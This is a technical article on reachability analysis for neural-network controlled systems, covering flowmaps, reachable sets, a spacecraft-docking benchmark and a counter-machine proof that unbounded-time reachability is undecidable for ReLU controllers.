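# Reachability analysis of neural-network controlled systems: undecidability and flowpipe overapproximation

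## Neural-network controlled systems, flowmaps and reachable sets

A neural-network controlled system (NNCS) is a physical process, such as a car, a quadrotor or a spacecraft, that takes its control input from a neural network. At regular intervals the network reads the state of the process and sets a thrust, a torque or an acceleration, which holds until the next reading. Reachability analysis is the study of which states the system can enter from a given set of starting states. Its usual purpose is to check safety, since an engineer who knows every state that a car and its controller can enter also knows whether those states include a collision.

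Engineers often train such controllers by reinforcement learning, in which a program adjusts the network to raise a numerical reward. Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026) point out in *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* that this gives no formal guarantee about the resulting controller. Checking the network on its own gives no such guarantee either, because its outputs affect the process and so change its own later inputs. ARCH-COMP, a yearly friendly competition between verification tools, has a category for this closed loop. Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026) list the category's twelve test systems in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, including an adaptive cruise control, an aircraft collision-avoidance system and a docking spacecraft.

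No algorithm decides reachability for every neural-network controlled system (NNCS), so tools compute sets that contain all reachable states, called flowpipes. This section gives the definitions needed to state both facts exactly.

### The controller

Schilling and Zimmermann (2024), in *The Reachability Problem for Neural-Network Control Systems*, define a feedforward network from the bottom up. A neuron takes numbers x₁, …, xₘ, multiplies each by a weight cᵢ, adds a constant b (the bias) and applies a fixed function σ (the activation function) to the sum:

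σ(c₁x₁ + … + cₘxₘ + b)

A layer is a set of neurons that all receive the same inputs. A network is a sequence of layers in which each layer after the first takes the previous layer's outputs as its inputs. Every layer except the last is called a hidden layer. No connection runs backwards, so the network's output depends only on its current input. Training sets the weights and biases, which are fixed by the time of verification. The network is then a function κ from states to control inputs.

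Three activation functions recur in this field.

- ReLU, the rectified linear unit, is max(y, 0).
- The sigmoid is 1/(1 + e⁻ʸ), which lies between 0 and 1.
- The hyperbolic tangent, tanh(y), has a similar S-shape and lies between −1 and 1.

A ReLU network is piecewise linear, meaning that its input space splits into finitely many regions with flat sides, and on each region the network is a linear function plus a constant. It has kinks at the borders between regions, where it has no derivative. Sigmoid and tanh networks are smooth and, apart from trivial cases, are not linear on any region. Some verification tools handle only one kind of network.

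Here is a ReLU network small enough to check by hand. It has one input x and two hidden neurons, which compute ReLU(−x) and ReLU(x). The output neuron has no activation function and subtracts the second from the first:

κ(x) = ReLU(−x) − ReLU(x)

The network computes −x. For x = 0.8, the hidden neurons give 0 and 0.8, so the output is −0.8. For x = −0.8, they give 0.8 and 0, so the output is 0.8.

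Real controllers usually do some arithmetic before or after the network. *POLAR-Express* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2023), a paper on the reachability tool of that name, models this arithmetic as separate modules. The module before the network might turn two positions into a distance, and the one after it might keep the output within the actuator's range. In the definitions below, κ includes both modules.

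### The plant and the control loop

The plant is the physical process itself. A differential equation

x′ = f(x, u)

gives the rate of change x′ of the state x when the control input is u. Both x and u may be vectors: a car's state might hold its position and speed, and its input an acceleration.

Wang and colleagues assume that f is at least locally Lipschitz continuous. This means that around every state there is a region with a constant L such that, for the same input u, the rates of change at two states x and y in the region differ by at most L times the distance between x and y. The assumption rules out branching. Take x′ = 2√|x| with x(0) = 0, which violates it, because the square root is infinitely steep at zero. The state can stay at 0 forever, or it can follow x(t) = t², and the equation permits both. With a locally Lipschitz f, each initial state and constant input have exactly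 one trajectory for as long as the solution exists. (It need not exist forever: x′ = x² is locally Lipschitz, and from x(0) = 1 its solution runs off to infinity at t = 1.)

The controller acts only at times 0, δ, 2δ and so on, where δ is the length of the control step. At time kδ it reads the state x(kδ) and computes uₖ = κ(x(kδ)). The plant then evolves under x′ = f(x, uₖ) until time (k+1)δ. Keeping the input constant between steps is called a zero-order hold. *POLAR* (Huang, Fan and colleagues, 2021), the earlier version of POLAR-Express, writes the hold as a second differential equation, u′ = 0, which lets a tool for ordinary differential equations treat the input as another state variable. The model also assumes that the network computes its output instantly, which Chen and Sankaranarayanan justify in *Reachability Analysis for Cyber-Physical Systems* by the short response time of neural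 networks.

Suppose the small network above controls the plant x′ = u with a control step of 0.5. If the state is xₖ at the start of a step, the input is −xₖ for the whole step. After a further time s, with s between 0 and 0.5, the state is xₖ − s·xₖ = (1 − s)xₖ, so each full step halves the state. If the initial states fill [−1, 1], the states at the next two control steps fill exactly [−0.5, 0.5] and then [−0.25, 0.25].

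The length of the hold is part of the model, just as the network is. With a control step δ in place of 0.5, the same calculation gives xₖ₊₁ = (1 − δ)xₖ. At δ = 1 the state is 0 after one step. At δ = 2 it changes sign at every step without shrinking, and at δ = 3 it doubles in size at every step. Without the hold the equation becomes x′ = −x, and after 0.5 time units the state has shrunk to about 0.61 of its initial value instead of 0.5. One of the four tools in the 2026 competition, immrax, supports only controllers that act continuously. Sasaki and colleagues note that it treats every test system as if the hold were absent, so its results are for slightly different systems.

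Schilling and Zimmermann instead model the plant in discrete time, with a function P that gives the next state from the current state and input. One step of the control loop is then xₖ₊₁ = P(xₖ, κ(xₖ)). The one-dimensional example also has this form, with P(x, u) = x + 0.5u. A discrete-time model leaves out the motion between control steps.

### The flowmap

In the absence of noise, the initial state and the elapsed time determine the current state. The function that gives the state from those two quantities is the flowmap, Φ(x₀, t). Its definition goes step by step. Let φ(x, s, u) be the state of the plant after time s when it starts at x under the constant input u. Then Φ(x₀, 0) = x₀, and for any time t in the control step from kδ to (k+1)δ,

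Φ(x₀, t) = φ(xₖ, t − kδ, κ(xₖ)), where xₖ = Φ(x₀, kδ).

The state at time t depends on the state at the start of the current control step, which depends on the state at the start of the previous step, and so on back to x₀. In the one-dimensional example, this recursion has the closed form Φ(x₀, 0.5k + s) = (1 − s)x₀/2ᵏ. At t = 0.8, k is 1 and s is 0.3, so the state is 0.35x₀.

Such a formula is rare. Most nonlinear differential equations have no solution in terms of elementary functions, so even φ usually has no formula. If the plant is linear, φ may have one. For example, *Safe and Reliable Training of Learning-Based Aerospace Controllers* (2024) gives a formula for the position and velocity of a docking spacecraft after time T under constant thrust. But the loop feeds the output of φ back through the network at every control step, so after 100 steps the expression for Φ contains 100 nested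 copies of κ. With a ReLU network and a linear plant, the state at each control step is still a piecewise linear function of x₀, but the number of pieces can grow with each step. In one dimension, if one turn of the loop has p linear pieces, k turns can have as many as pᵏ.

A computer can still approximate Φ(x₀, t) for any single x₀ by stepping through the recursion numerically, but it is difficult to draw conclusions about all x₀ at once.

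With noise, one initial state has many possible trajectories, and a reachable set has to include them all. For example, the unicycle model in the 2026 competition, which represents a simple car, includes an unknown error of up to 0.0001 in its acceleration. The definitions below leave noise out.

### Reachable sets and safety

Let X₀ be the set of initial states. It may represent uncertainty about where the system starts, the error of a position sensor, or a range of situations the designer wants to cover. We can use the flowmap to define four kinds of reachable set.

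| Reachable set | Definition | One-dimensional example |
|---|---|---|
| at time t | all Φ(x₀, t) with x₀ in X₀ | [−0.25, 0.25] at t = 1 |
| over the interval from a to b | all Φ(x₀, t) with x₀ in X₀ and a ≤ t ≤ b | [−0.5, 0.5] from t = 0.5 to t = 1 |
| up to the horizon T | the same, with 0 ≤ t ≤ T | [−1, 1] for every T |
| over unbounded time | the same, with t ≥ 0 | [−1, 1] |

The horizon is the length of time that the analysis covers, often as a number K of control steps, so that T = Kδ.

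The reachable set over a time interval can contain states that are in neither the set at its start nor the set at its end. Consider a cart with position p and velocity v, where p′ = v and v′ = u. It starts at p = 0 with v = 1, and the controller holds u = −4 for one control step of 0.5 time units. The position is t − 2t², which is 0 at the start and end of the step but 0.125 halfway through. Checking only the start and end would miss a collision with a wall at p = 0.1. Kresse and colleagues therefore compute two sets for each step, one for the states at its end and one for all states reached during the step.

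The designer specifies a set U of unsafe states, such as those where two cars overlap or a car exceeds the speed limit. The system is safe up to the horizon T if its reachable set up to T is disjoint from U, and it is safe for all time if the same holds for its reachable set over unbounded time. Safety fails exactly when some unsafe state is reachable, so an algorithm that decides reachability would also decide safety.

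Most tools work with a finite horizon. Besides convenience, Chen and Sankaranarayanan give two reasons for this. Engineers often know that any failure will show up within a certain time, and many models have parameters that drift, which makes the models invalid in the long run. Landing and docking manoeuvres also end after a finite time. But if a controller has to run indefinitely, a proof for the first ten seconds does not cover its behaviour after that.

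A computed superset of the reachable set proves safety if it avoids U, because the reachable set then avoids U too. If the superset intersects U, the result is "unknown", because the intersection may contain only states that the system never enters. In the one-dimensional example with U = {x : |x| ≥ 1.2}, the enclosures [−1.1, 1.1] and [−1.3, 1.3] both contain the reachable set, but only the first proves safety.

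Some test problems require every trajectory to reach a goal region within the horizon, instead of avoiding an unsafe region. A superset of the reachable set can also prove this, because if the superset at some time within the horizon lies inside the goal, so does every trajectory at that time.

### What simulation leaves open

Engineers test controllers mostly by simulation, which follows one trajectory from one initial state. A run that enters U is strong evidence that the system is unsafe, but not quite proof, because numerical integration and rounding introduce small errors. The developers of CORA, another tool in the competition, first try random simulations. When one violates the requirement, they repeat that run with guaranteed enclosures because "simulations are not sound".

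The gap is much wider in the other direction. X₀ normally contains infinitely many states, so any finite number of runs leaves nearly all of them untried. Chen and Sankaranarayanan simulated 5,000 random trajectories of a model with three state variables and four modes of operation, and only 6 of them entered one of the modes. They also mention more realistic systems in which nearly 100 million random simulations did not expose a violation that a more exhaustive search found quite easily. Neither case involves a neural network. If the bad initial states make up one part in 100 million of X₀, 100 million independent random runs have about a 37% chance of missing all of them.

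Neural networks can make matters worse, since a few neurons suffice to hide a failure. Add three ReLU neurons to the controller of the one-dimensional example, so that it computes

−x + 10,000·[ReLU(x − 0.5001) − 2·ReLU(x − 0.5005) + ReLU(x − 0.5009)].

The bracket is zero except between 0.5001 and 0.5009, where the extra term rises to a peak of 4 and falls back. Suppose states with |x| ≥ 2 are unsafe and a tester runs 2,001 simulations, one from each multiple of 0.001 in [−1, 1]. None starts inside the narrow interval, and after the first step all are within [−0.5, 0.5], so none enters it later. Every run shrinks towards zero exactly as before. But from x₀ = 0.5005 the control input is 3.4995, and half a time unit later the state is about 2.25, which is unsafe. Choosing 2,001 starting points at random would still miss the violation about nine times in ten, because the initial states that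 lead to it fill only about one part in 20,000 of [−1, 1].

Simulation can become part of a proof if one also knows how fast the flowmap can change with the initial state. With the original controller, the distance between any two initial states halves over the first step. A single run from 0, which stays at 0, therefore proves that every state in [−1, 1] ends the step within [−0.5, 0.5]. With the altered controller, the distance can grow by a factor of about 5,000. A state that starts 0.0005 away from the nearest simulated one may end the step 2.5 away from it, so the 2,001 runs do not prove that the limit of 2 holds. A useful bound on the rate of change is hard to get for a large network in a loop with a nonlinear plant.

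### A spacecraft that has to slow down

One of Wang and colleagues' test systems models spacecraft docking in two dimensions. A small spacecraft, the deputy, uses its thrusters to approach another, the chief, at the origin of the coordinate system. *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance* (2022), which reports on training controllers for the same task, describes docking as common and challenging, with a high risk of failure if an error leads to a collision.

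The deputy has a position (x, y) in metres and a velocity (vx, vy) in metres per second. The control inputs are two thrust forces, fx and fy, in newtons. The plant is

- x′ = vx
- y′ = vy
- vx′ = 2n·vy + 3n²·x + fx/12
- vy′ = −2n·vx + fy/12

The 12 is the deputy's mass in kilograms, and n = 0.001027 radians per second is the mean motion, the angular speed of the orbit, or about one revolution every 102 minutes. These are the Clohessy–Wiltshire equations, a linear approximation of how two nearby objects in orbit move relative to each other. The terms with n are small. At a distance of 25 metres, 3n²x is less than a thousandth of the acceleration from one newton of thrust.

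The network has two hidden layers of 64 tanh neurons. Its six inputs are the rescaled positions and velocities, the speed, and the current speed limit. Its two outputs pass through another tanh, which keeps each thrust between −1 and 1 newton.

The safety requirement is a speed limit that depends on position:

√(vx² + vy²) ≤ v_safe, where v_safe = 0.2 + 2n·√(x² + y²)

The deputy may move at up to about 0.41 metres per second when it is 100 metres from the origin, and up to 0.2 at the origin. *Investigating the Impact of Choice on Deep Reinforcement Learning for Space Controls* (2024) explains that such a limit makes the deputy slow down on its approach so that it can dock safely. The designers chose the slope 2n because it relates to the elliptical paths that an unpowered spacecraft follows around the chief.

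Wang and colleagues treat v_safe as a fifth state variable with its own differential equation. Differentiating the formula gives v_safe′ = 2n·(x·vx + y·vy)/√(x² + y²); their paper has v_safe in the denominator instead of the distance, apparently by mistake. With the fifth variable, the unsafe set has a simple polynomial description, vx² + vy² > v_safe². A small drawback is that the initial set, read as a box, includes combinations that cannot occur, such as the nearest position with the highest speed limit. This set has x and y in [24, 26], both velocities equal to −0.1378, and v_safe in [0.2697, 0.2755].

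The task is to prove that the deputy stays within the speed limit throughout 120 control steps. The deputy starts at a speed of about 0.195, which is below the limit everywhere, so it can only exceed the limit by accelerating. Just one second of full thrust towards the chief on both axes would raise its speed to about 0.31.

The 2026 competition uses a harder version of this model. The network's two hidden layers have 256 neurons each. On both axes, the initial positions range over [70, 106] and the initial velocities over [−0.28, 0.28]. The control step is one second and the horizon is 40 seconds. In the corner of the initial set where the deputy is nearest and fastest, its speed is about 0.396 and the limit is 0.403, so the initial margin is less than one centimetre per second.

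## A ReLU controller that simulates a counter machine: the proof of undecidability

The docking problem has a horizon of 40 seconds. Without a horizon, the question is whether a system can ever enter an unsafe state, and no algorithm answers that correctly for every NNCS. Schilling and Zimmermann prove this by building ReLU controllers that run programs written for a very simple computer, the two-counter machine. Marvin Minsky showed in the 1960s that no algorithm can tell which of these programs eventually stop. An algorithm that decided reachability for every NNCS could be used to tell which ones stop, so no such algorithm can exist.

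### Two-counter machines

A two-counter machine has two counters, c₀ and c₁, and a program of numbered lines. Each counter holds a whole number from 0 upwards, with no upper limit. There are four instructions, in which i stands for 0 or 1:

- INC(i) adds 1 to counter i and goes to the next line.
- DEC(i) subtracts 1 from counter i, unless it is already 0, and goes to the next line.
- JZ(i, ℓ′), for "jump if zero", goes to line ℓ′ if counter i is 0, and to the next line otherwise.
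- STOP ends the run. It occupies the last line and no other.

The lines of a k-line program are numbered from 0 to k − 1, with STOP on line k − 1. A configuration (pc, c₀, c₁) describes the machine completely at any moment, where pc (for "program counter") is the current line number and c₀ and c₁ are the values of the two counters. Every run starts from (0, 0, 0), and every configuration has exactly one successor until the program stops. A run therefore either reaches line k − 1 or goes on forever, and the halting problem is to decide which, given the program.

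Schilling and Zimmermann rely on Minsky's 1967 book *Computation: Finite and Infinite Machines* for the undecidability of this problem. Counter machines are also called Minsky machines, as Lasota (2025) notes in *Lossy counter machines and timed automata*, citing a 1961 paper by Minsky.

A counter machine only counts up and down, but it is hard to predict because one large number can store a lot of data. A Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, moves a head along an endless tape of symbols. If the symbols are binary digits, those to the left of the head form one number and those to the right form another. Moving the head by one cell roughly doubles one number and halves the other. A counter machine can double a counter with a loop that repeatedly subtracts 1 from it and adds 2 to a spare counter, and it can halve one in a similar way. So three counters are enough to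 simulate any Turing machine.

Two counters are also enough, because one counter can hold three values a, b and c as the product 2ᵃ·3ᵇ·5ᶜ. Adding 1 to b means multiplying the product by 3, and b is zero exactly when 3 does not divide the product. The second counter is scratch space for these multiplications and divisions. The resulting program is extremely slow, but this does not affect whether it halts.

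Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no algorithm decides halting for Turing machines. If one did, a programmer could write a program that applies the algorithm to its own text, then loops forever if the answer is "stops" and stops if the answer is "runs forever", so either answer would be wrong.

### From instructions to neurons

The proof needs a ReLU network N with three inputs and three outputs that maps each configuration to its successor. Because N computes the successor, Schilling and Zimmermann can choose the plant P(x, u) = u, which takes the control input as its next state. The closed loop's state then runs through the machine's configurations, one per control step.

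A feedforward network cannot skip the lines that are not active. It computes something for every line at every step, and the effect of all lines but one has to vanish. For this it needs, for each line ℓ, a signal that is 1 if pc = ℓ and 0 if pc is any other whole number. Three ReLU neurons provide one:

a_ℓ = ReLU(pc − ℓ + 1) − 2·ReLU(pc − ℓ) + ReLU(pc − ℓ − 1)

If pc is a whole number less than ℓ, all three terms are 0. At pc = ℓ the sum is 1 − 0 + 0 = 1, and at pc = ℓ + 1 it is 2 − 2 + 0 = 0. For larger pc the slopes 1, −2 and 1 cancel, so the signal stays at 0. The same triangular bump hid the failure in the altered controller of the one-dimensional example. The signal takes intermediate values between whole numbers, but the state always consists of whole numbers, because the run starts from whole numbers and all weights and biases are whole numbers. Schilling and Zimmermann connect their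 neurons a little differently and get the same values on whole numbers.

With this signal, each instruction needs only a few more neurons. Schilling and Zimmermann call these small networks gadgets. Below, a is the signal for the line that holds the instruction. The instructions for c₁ work the same way.

| Instruction on line ℓ | Next c₀ | Next pc |
|---|---|---|
| INC(0) | c₀ + a | pc + a |
| DEC(0) | ReLU(c₀ − a) | pc + a |
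| JZ(0, ℓ′) | c₀ | pc + a + (ℓ′ − ℓ − 1)·ReLU(a − c₀) |

If a is 0, every row leaves c₀ and pc unchanged. If a is 1, the first two rows do what INC and DEC require. In the third, the term ReLU(a − c₀) is 1 only if the line is active and the counter is 0. In that case, the next line number is ℓ + 1 + (ℓ′ − ℓ − 1), which is ℓ′. If the counter is positive, the term is 0 and the next line is ℓ + 1. This is one way to implement the jump, and Schilling and Zimmermann's gadget has the same outputs.

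The complete network runs the k − 1 gadgets, one for each line except STOP, in parallel and adds their outputs. Until the program reaches STOP, one gadget carries out its instruction and the other k − 2 return the current configuration unchanged. The sum therefore contains k − 2 extra copies of each current value v, which the output layer removes by subtracting (k − 2)·v. Once the program has reached STOP, all k − 1 gadgets return v, so the subtraction leaves one copy and the state does not change.

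The initial set contains only (0, 0, 0), and the target contains all states with pc = k − 1 and non-negative counters. The system reaches the target if and only if the program stops. An algorithm that decided reachability for every NNCS could therefore be used to decide whether any two-counter program stops, because the recipe above mechanically converts each program into a network. Deciding this for all two-counter programs is impossible, so no such algorithm exists. With the target as the unsafe set, the same argument shows that safety for all time is undecidable.

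### Two programs, traced by hand

Here is a program with three lines:

- 0: INC(0)
- 1: JZ(0, 0)
- 2: STOP

Adding up its two gadgets and subtracting one copy of the configuration gives the whole network:

- next pc = pc + a₀ + a₁ − 2·ReLU(a₁ − c₀)
- next c₀ = c₀ + a₀
- next c₁ = c₁

If line 1 becomes JZ(1, 0), it tests the other counter. In the network, c₁ then replaces c₀ inside the last ReLU, and everything else stays the same. The table shows the state (pc, c₀, c₁) of both systems.

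| Control step | With JZ(0, 0) | With JZ(1, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |
| 1 | (1, 1, 0) | (1, 1, 0) |
| 2 | (2, 1, 0) | (0, 1, 0) |
| 3 | (2, 1, 0) | (1, 2, 0) |
| 4 | (2, 1, 0) | (0, 2, 0) |

After control step 1, both systems are in the state (1, 1, 0), with a₀ = 0 and a₁ = 1, but their next line numbers differ. In the first system, ReLU(1 − 1) is 0 and the next line number is 1 + 0 + 1 − 0 = 2, which is STOP. In the second, ReLU(1 − 0) is 1 and the next line number is 1 + 0 + 1 − 2 = 0. The second program goes back to the start, and c₀ grows by 1 every two control steps forever.

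If the states with pc = 2 are unsafe, the first system is unsafe and the second is safe for all time. The second is safe because c₁ never changes, so line 1 always jumps back. Undecidability allows such proofs for individual systems but rules out a single procedure that gives the right answer for all of them.

Goldbach's conjecture holds that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. A program can check these even numbers in order, trying every way to split each one, and stop at the first that is not the sum of two primes. Some two-counter machine does the same, and some ReLU controller simulates that machine. The resulting system can reach its target if and only if the conjecture is false, so an algorithm for reachability would settle the conjecture, along with every other conjecture that a single counterexample would refute.

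### How small the network can be

Reachability is undecidable even for simple networks. All weights are whole numbers, the network has three inputs, three outputs and six hidden layers regardless of the program, and there is a single initial state. The target can simply require one output to equal a given whole number. Schilling and Zimmermann state this as a corollary of their theorem.

Only the width of the layers depends on the program, because each line adds a gadget. The width can also be fixed if the initial state may vary, although the paper does not spell this out. Some two-counter machines are universal: they can run any program encoded as a number in one of their counters. The network for such a machine has a fixed size and fixed weights, yet no algorithm can decide for every n whether the controlled system reaches its target from the initial state (0, n, 0).

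Schilling and Zimmermann also reduce the six hidden layers to one, which requires more state variables. They place the original hidden layers side by side as separate tracks in one wide layer. At each control step, every track computes its own layer, and the plant passes the result to the next track as part of the next state. One control step of the original system therefore takes seven steps, one for each hidden layer and one for the output layer.

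In the meantime, some tracks process meaningless values, which might match the target by chance. Seven extra state variables prevent this. One of them is 1 and the rest are 0, and the 1 moves one place at every control step. The target also requires the 1 to be back in its initial place, which happens only every seven steps. The number of inputs and outputs now grows with the program, because the intermediate results have become part of the state.

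### A plant in continuous time

Schilling and Zimmermann do not treat plants in continuous time, but a small change to the controller covers them.

Take the plant x′ = u, now with three state variables, and a control step of 1. Let the controller compute κ(x) = N(x) − x, where N is the network that simulates the program. If the state at the start of a control step is xₖ, then after a further time s, with s between 0 and 1, it is

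xₖ + s·(N(xₖ) − xₖ)

At s = 1 this is N(xₖ), the next configuration. The state moves along a straight line from one configuration to the next and arrives exactly when the controller reads it again. The controller needs no additional neurons, because the output layer of N already subtracts k − 2 copies of the configuration and now subtracts k − 1 instead. For a control step of length δ, dividing the output by δ has the same effect.

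Between two readings the state passes through points that are not configurations, and one of them might lie in the target. This cannot happen here, because STOP is on the last line. As long as the program has not stopped, the line numbers at both ends of a control step are at most k − 2. On the straight line between them, pc is never greater than the larger of the two, so it stays below k − 1. The system therefore enters the set pc = k − 1 at some real time t ≥ 0 exactly if the program stops. (A target on a middle line would not work. A jump from line 2 to line 5 passes through pc = 3 without executing line 3.)

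For the program with JZ(0, 0), the first control input is (1, 1, 0), the second is (1, 0, 0), and all later ones are zero. The state reaches (2, 1, 0) at t = 2 and stays there. With JZ(1, 0), pc moves back and forth between 0 and 1, while c₀ alternates between rising for one time unit and staying constant for one.

Reachability is thus undecidable even when the plant is the one from the one-dimensional example, which is about the simplest that a differential equation can describe. Restricting the plant to be linear does not make the problem decidable as long as the controller may be any ReLU network and time is unbounded.

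### What this means for the exact reachable set

No algorithm can compute, for every NNCS, the exact reachable set over unbounded time in a form that can be tested against a target. If one could, computing the set and applying the test would decide reachability. The condition on the form is necessary because the network, the plant and the initial set together already describe the reachable set exactly, but this description does not directly show whether a given state belongs to the set.

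Undecidability also limits tools that compute supersets of the reachable states. If a tool always finished, never declared an unsafe system safe, and proved every safe system safe, it would decide the safety question. So any tool that meets the first two conditions must fail to prove safety for some systems that are safe for all time. A better algorithm can prove more of these systems safe, but not all of them. For the systems in this proof, waiting for the program to stop confirms every "yes" to the reachability question, so the proofs that must sometimes be missing are proofs of safety.

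### What the proof depends on

The argument uses unbounded time, unbounded counters and exact arithmetic. If time is limited to K control steps and there is a single initial state, reachability becomes decidable, because one can run the loop K times and check whether it reaches the target.

The counters have no upper limit. If both had to stay below some number B, the machine would have at most k·B² configurations, and any longer run would visit some configuration twice and then repeat forever. Real systems do have limits, such as a spacecraft's maximum speed or the edges of a car's road, but a bounded state alone is not enough to restore decidability.

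Suppose the system stores a counter with value c as the number y = 2⁻ᶜ, which always lies between 0 and 1. Adding 1 to the counter now means halving y, subtracting 1 means doubling it up to a maximum of 1, and the counter is 0 exactly when y = 1. ReLU neurons can do all of this. With a as the line's signal again,

- INC gives y − ½·ReLU(y + a − 1)
- DEC gives 1 − ReLU(1 − y − ReLU(y + a − 1))
- the zero test is ReLU(a + 2y − 2)

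For a = 1 and y = ¼, which encodes a counter value of 2, INC gives ⅛, DEC gives ½, and the zero test gives 0. For a = 0, INC and DEC return y and the test gives 0. Starting from (0, 1, 1), the whole run keeps pc between 0 and k − 1 and the other two variables between 0 and 1. Some weights are now fractions, which Schilling and Zimmermann's definition of a network allows. Reachability is therefore also undecidable for systems confined to a bounded box. Their paper uses the simpler counters and does not include this variant.

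The second encoding instead needs unlimited precision. To hold a counter value of 1,100, the system must distinguish 2⁻¹¹⁰⁰ from 0. The usual 64-bit floating-point format cannot, since its smallest positive number is 2⁻¹⁰⁷⁴. The original encoding also fails in this format, but at a much larger counter value. Adding 1 to 2⁵³, about nine quadrillion, gives 2⁵³ again, so the counter gets stuck. A controller and a simulated plant that store three 64-bit numbers have at most 2¹⁹² states, or about 6 × 10⁵⁷. Reachability for them is therefore decidable by running the system until a state repeats, but this can take far too long to be practical.

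Physical noise breaks the proof more thoroughly, because it can move the state off the whole numbers. At pc = 0.5, for example, the signals for lines 0 and 1 are both 0.5, and the network half-executes both instructions at once. The proof assumes that no such disturbance occurs, so it leaves open whether reachability is still undecidable when every step adds a small unknown error, as in the unicycle model of the 2026 competition.

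The controllers in the proof also do not resemble trained ones. Reinforcement learning for a docking manoeuvre is unlikely to produce a controller that simulates a counter machine, and the theorem does not imply that a tool will fail on any particular spacecraft.

### Earlier results and a common shortcut

Undecidability in such systems was known well before neural-network controllers became common. Schilling and Zimmermann trace it to Cristopher Moore, who showed in 1990 that no algorithm can decide certain questions about repeatedly applying a piecewise linear map of the plane, such as whether it has periodic behaviour. In 1991 Hava Siegelmann and Eduardo Sontag proved undecidability for recurrent neural networks, which feed their outputs back into themselves. Their activation function was a ReLU cut off at 1, so every neuron's value stays between 0 and 1. In 1996 Heikki Hyötyniemi encoded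 two-counter machines in recurrent networks with ordinary ReLU neurons.

A recurrent network is in effect an NNCS without a plant, or with a plant that only feeds the output back. Schilling and Zimmermann acknowledge this and call the value of their own encoding "mainly pedagogical", which seems fair. Their result will not have surprised anyone who knew Hyötyniemi's, but the proof is short and is stated for the systems that verification tools take as input.

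In other results, the difficulty comes from the plant. Koiran and Moore showed in 1999 that maps given by a single smooth formula in one or two dimensions can simulate universal Turing machines. A plant of that kind makes reachability undecidable even if the controller does nothing. Schilling and Zimmermann therefore ask whether the problem becomes tractable for a simpler class of plants, and prove that it does not.

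The standard reference for hybrid automata is a 1998 paper by Thomas Henzinger, Peter Kopke, Anuj Puri and Pravin Varaiya. A hybrid automaton has a finite set of modes, each with its own differential equation, and rules for jumping between them. Reachability is undecidable even for linear hybrid automata, in which every variable changes at a constant rate within each mode. This is plausible because such an automaton can simulate a counter machine. Each program line gets its own mode, and in the mode for INC(0), c₀ grows at rate 1 for one time unit while c₁ stays constant. The jump rules can test whether a counter is 0.

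Papers on verification tools tend to cover undecidability in one sentence. In the POLAR paper, Huang and colleagues write that reachability is undecidable because an NNCS is "more expressive than two-counter machines", but they give no construction. *Taming Reachability Analysis of DNN-Controlled Systems via Abstraction-Based Training* (Tian, Zhi and colleagues, 2022) makes the same argument about systems controlled by explicit programmed rules, and adds that matters can only be worse with neural networks, which are hard to interpret. It cites Minsky's 1967 book, the right source for counter machines, but whether people can interpret a network has no bearing on whether it can simulate a program. The argument still needs a network that carries out the rules, which the ReLU gadgets provide.

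The POLAR paper cites *A theory of timed automata* (Alur and Dill, 1994) for its claim about two-counter machines. The citation is confusing at first because that paper is best known for a decidability result. A timed automaton is a finite automaton with clocks that all advance at the same rate. Its transitions may reset clocks to 0 and compare them with constants. The paper shows that an algorithm can decide whether a timed automaton accepts at least one input, and the same algorithm can decide whether it can reach a given state. The problem is PSPACE-complete, so it is computationally hard. It is decidable because a clock's exact value no longer matters once it exceeds the largest constant in the automaton, so finitely many cases cover all clock values.

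Alur and Dill mention the undecidable problem that the POLAR paper needs later, in the proof of a theorem on comparing two timed automata. There they recall, without proving it, that halting is undecidable for deterministic two-counter machines. The citation most likely refers to this statement, although Huang and colleagues do not say which result they mean. Their introduction cites the same paper for the undecidability of exact reachability in general nonlinear systems. It fits that claim less well, because the clocks of a timed automaton have no nonlinear dynamics. Koiran and Moore would have been a better reference.

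Alur and Dill use counter machines to show that other questions about timed automata are undecidable, including whether an automaton accepts every possible input. They encode one configuration of the machine in each unit of time and represent a counter's value by the number of times a certain symbol occurs in that unit. Because time is continuous, a unit can hold any number of symbols. A timed automaton can recognise every sequence that contains a mistake, so it accepts all inputs exactly when the machine has no correct run of the required kind.

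Small extensions to the clocks can make even reachability undecidable. Alur and Dill show that deciding whether an automaton accepts anything becomes impossible once its transitions may add clock values together. A later paper on *additive clock constraints* simulates a two-counter machine with only four clocks and conditions of the form x + y = 1. Miller, in *Semi-linear Hybrid Automata*, also gets undecidability by allowing algebraic numbers such as √2 as constants. Whether reachability is decidable therefore depends on whether the model can store an unbounded count, change it by exactly 1 and test it for zero, not simply on whether it has real-valued variables.

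ReLU networks in a loop can do all three. The gadgets do not carry over directly to sigmoid and tanh networks, which have no kinks and so cannot produce a signal that is exactly 0 on one stretch and positive on another. If the plant can be arbitrary, reachability is undecidable for those networks too, because a plant like Koiran and Moore's can perform the computation by itself. With a trivial plant, showing undecidability for those networks would need a different proof.

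## What can still be decided or computed exactly

The undecidability proof relies on unbounded time. Two other obstacles to computing exact reachable sets are easy to confuse with undecidability. Most flowmaps have no closed-form expression, and exact computation over bounded time, where possible, may take far too long.

Finding a formula for the flowmap and deciding reachability are separate problems. For the controllers that simulate counter machines, one could write out the flowmap in full for any fixed number of steps, yet reachability over unbounded time is undecidable. The system x′ = u − x·exp(x²) has no obvious formula for its solutions, but it is easy to analyse with the controller −x and the initial set [−1, 1]. The input always lies between −1 and 1, so x′ is negative at x = 1 and positive at x = −1, and the state never leaves the interval.

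### Exact sets for a ReLU controller and a linear plant

Take a ReLU controller and a discrete-time plant P(x, u) = Ax + Bu + c, where A and B are matrices and c is a vector. Let the initial set be a polyhedron, which is the set of all points that satisfy some finite list of linear inequalities. An algorithm can then compute the exact reachable set at each control step:

1. Split the polyhedron wherever the input to a neuron in the first hidden layer changes sign. On each part, every ReLU in that layer either passes on its input or outputs 0, so the layer is linear there, up to a constant.
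2. Split the parts again in the same way for each further hidden layer.
3. On each final part, Ax + Bκ(x) + c is a linear function plus a constant, so it maps the part to another polyhedron.

The result is a finite union of polyhedra, and the next control step repeats the procedure for each one. If the unsafe set is also a polyhedron, linear programming can test whether it intersects any of them.

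In the one-dimensional example, [−1, 1] splits at 0 into [−1, 0] and [0, 1], which the first step maps to [−0.5, 0] and [0, 0.5]. Neither has 0 in its interior, so neither splits again, and every later step has two polyhedra.

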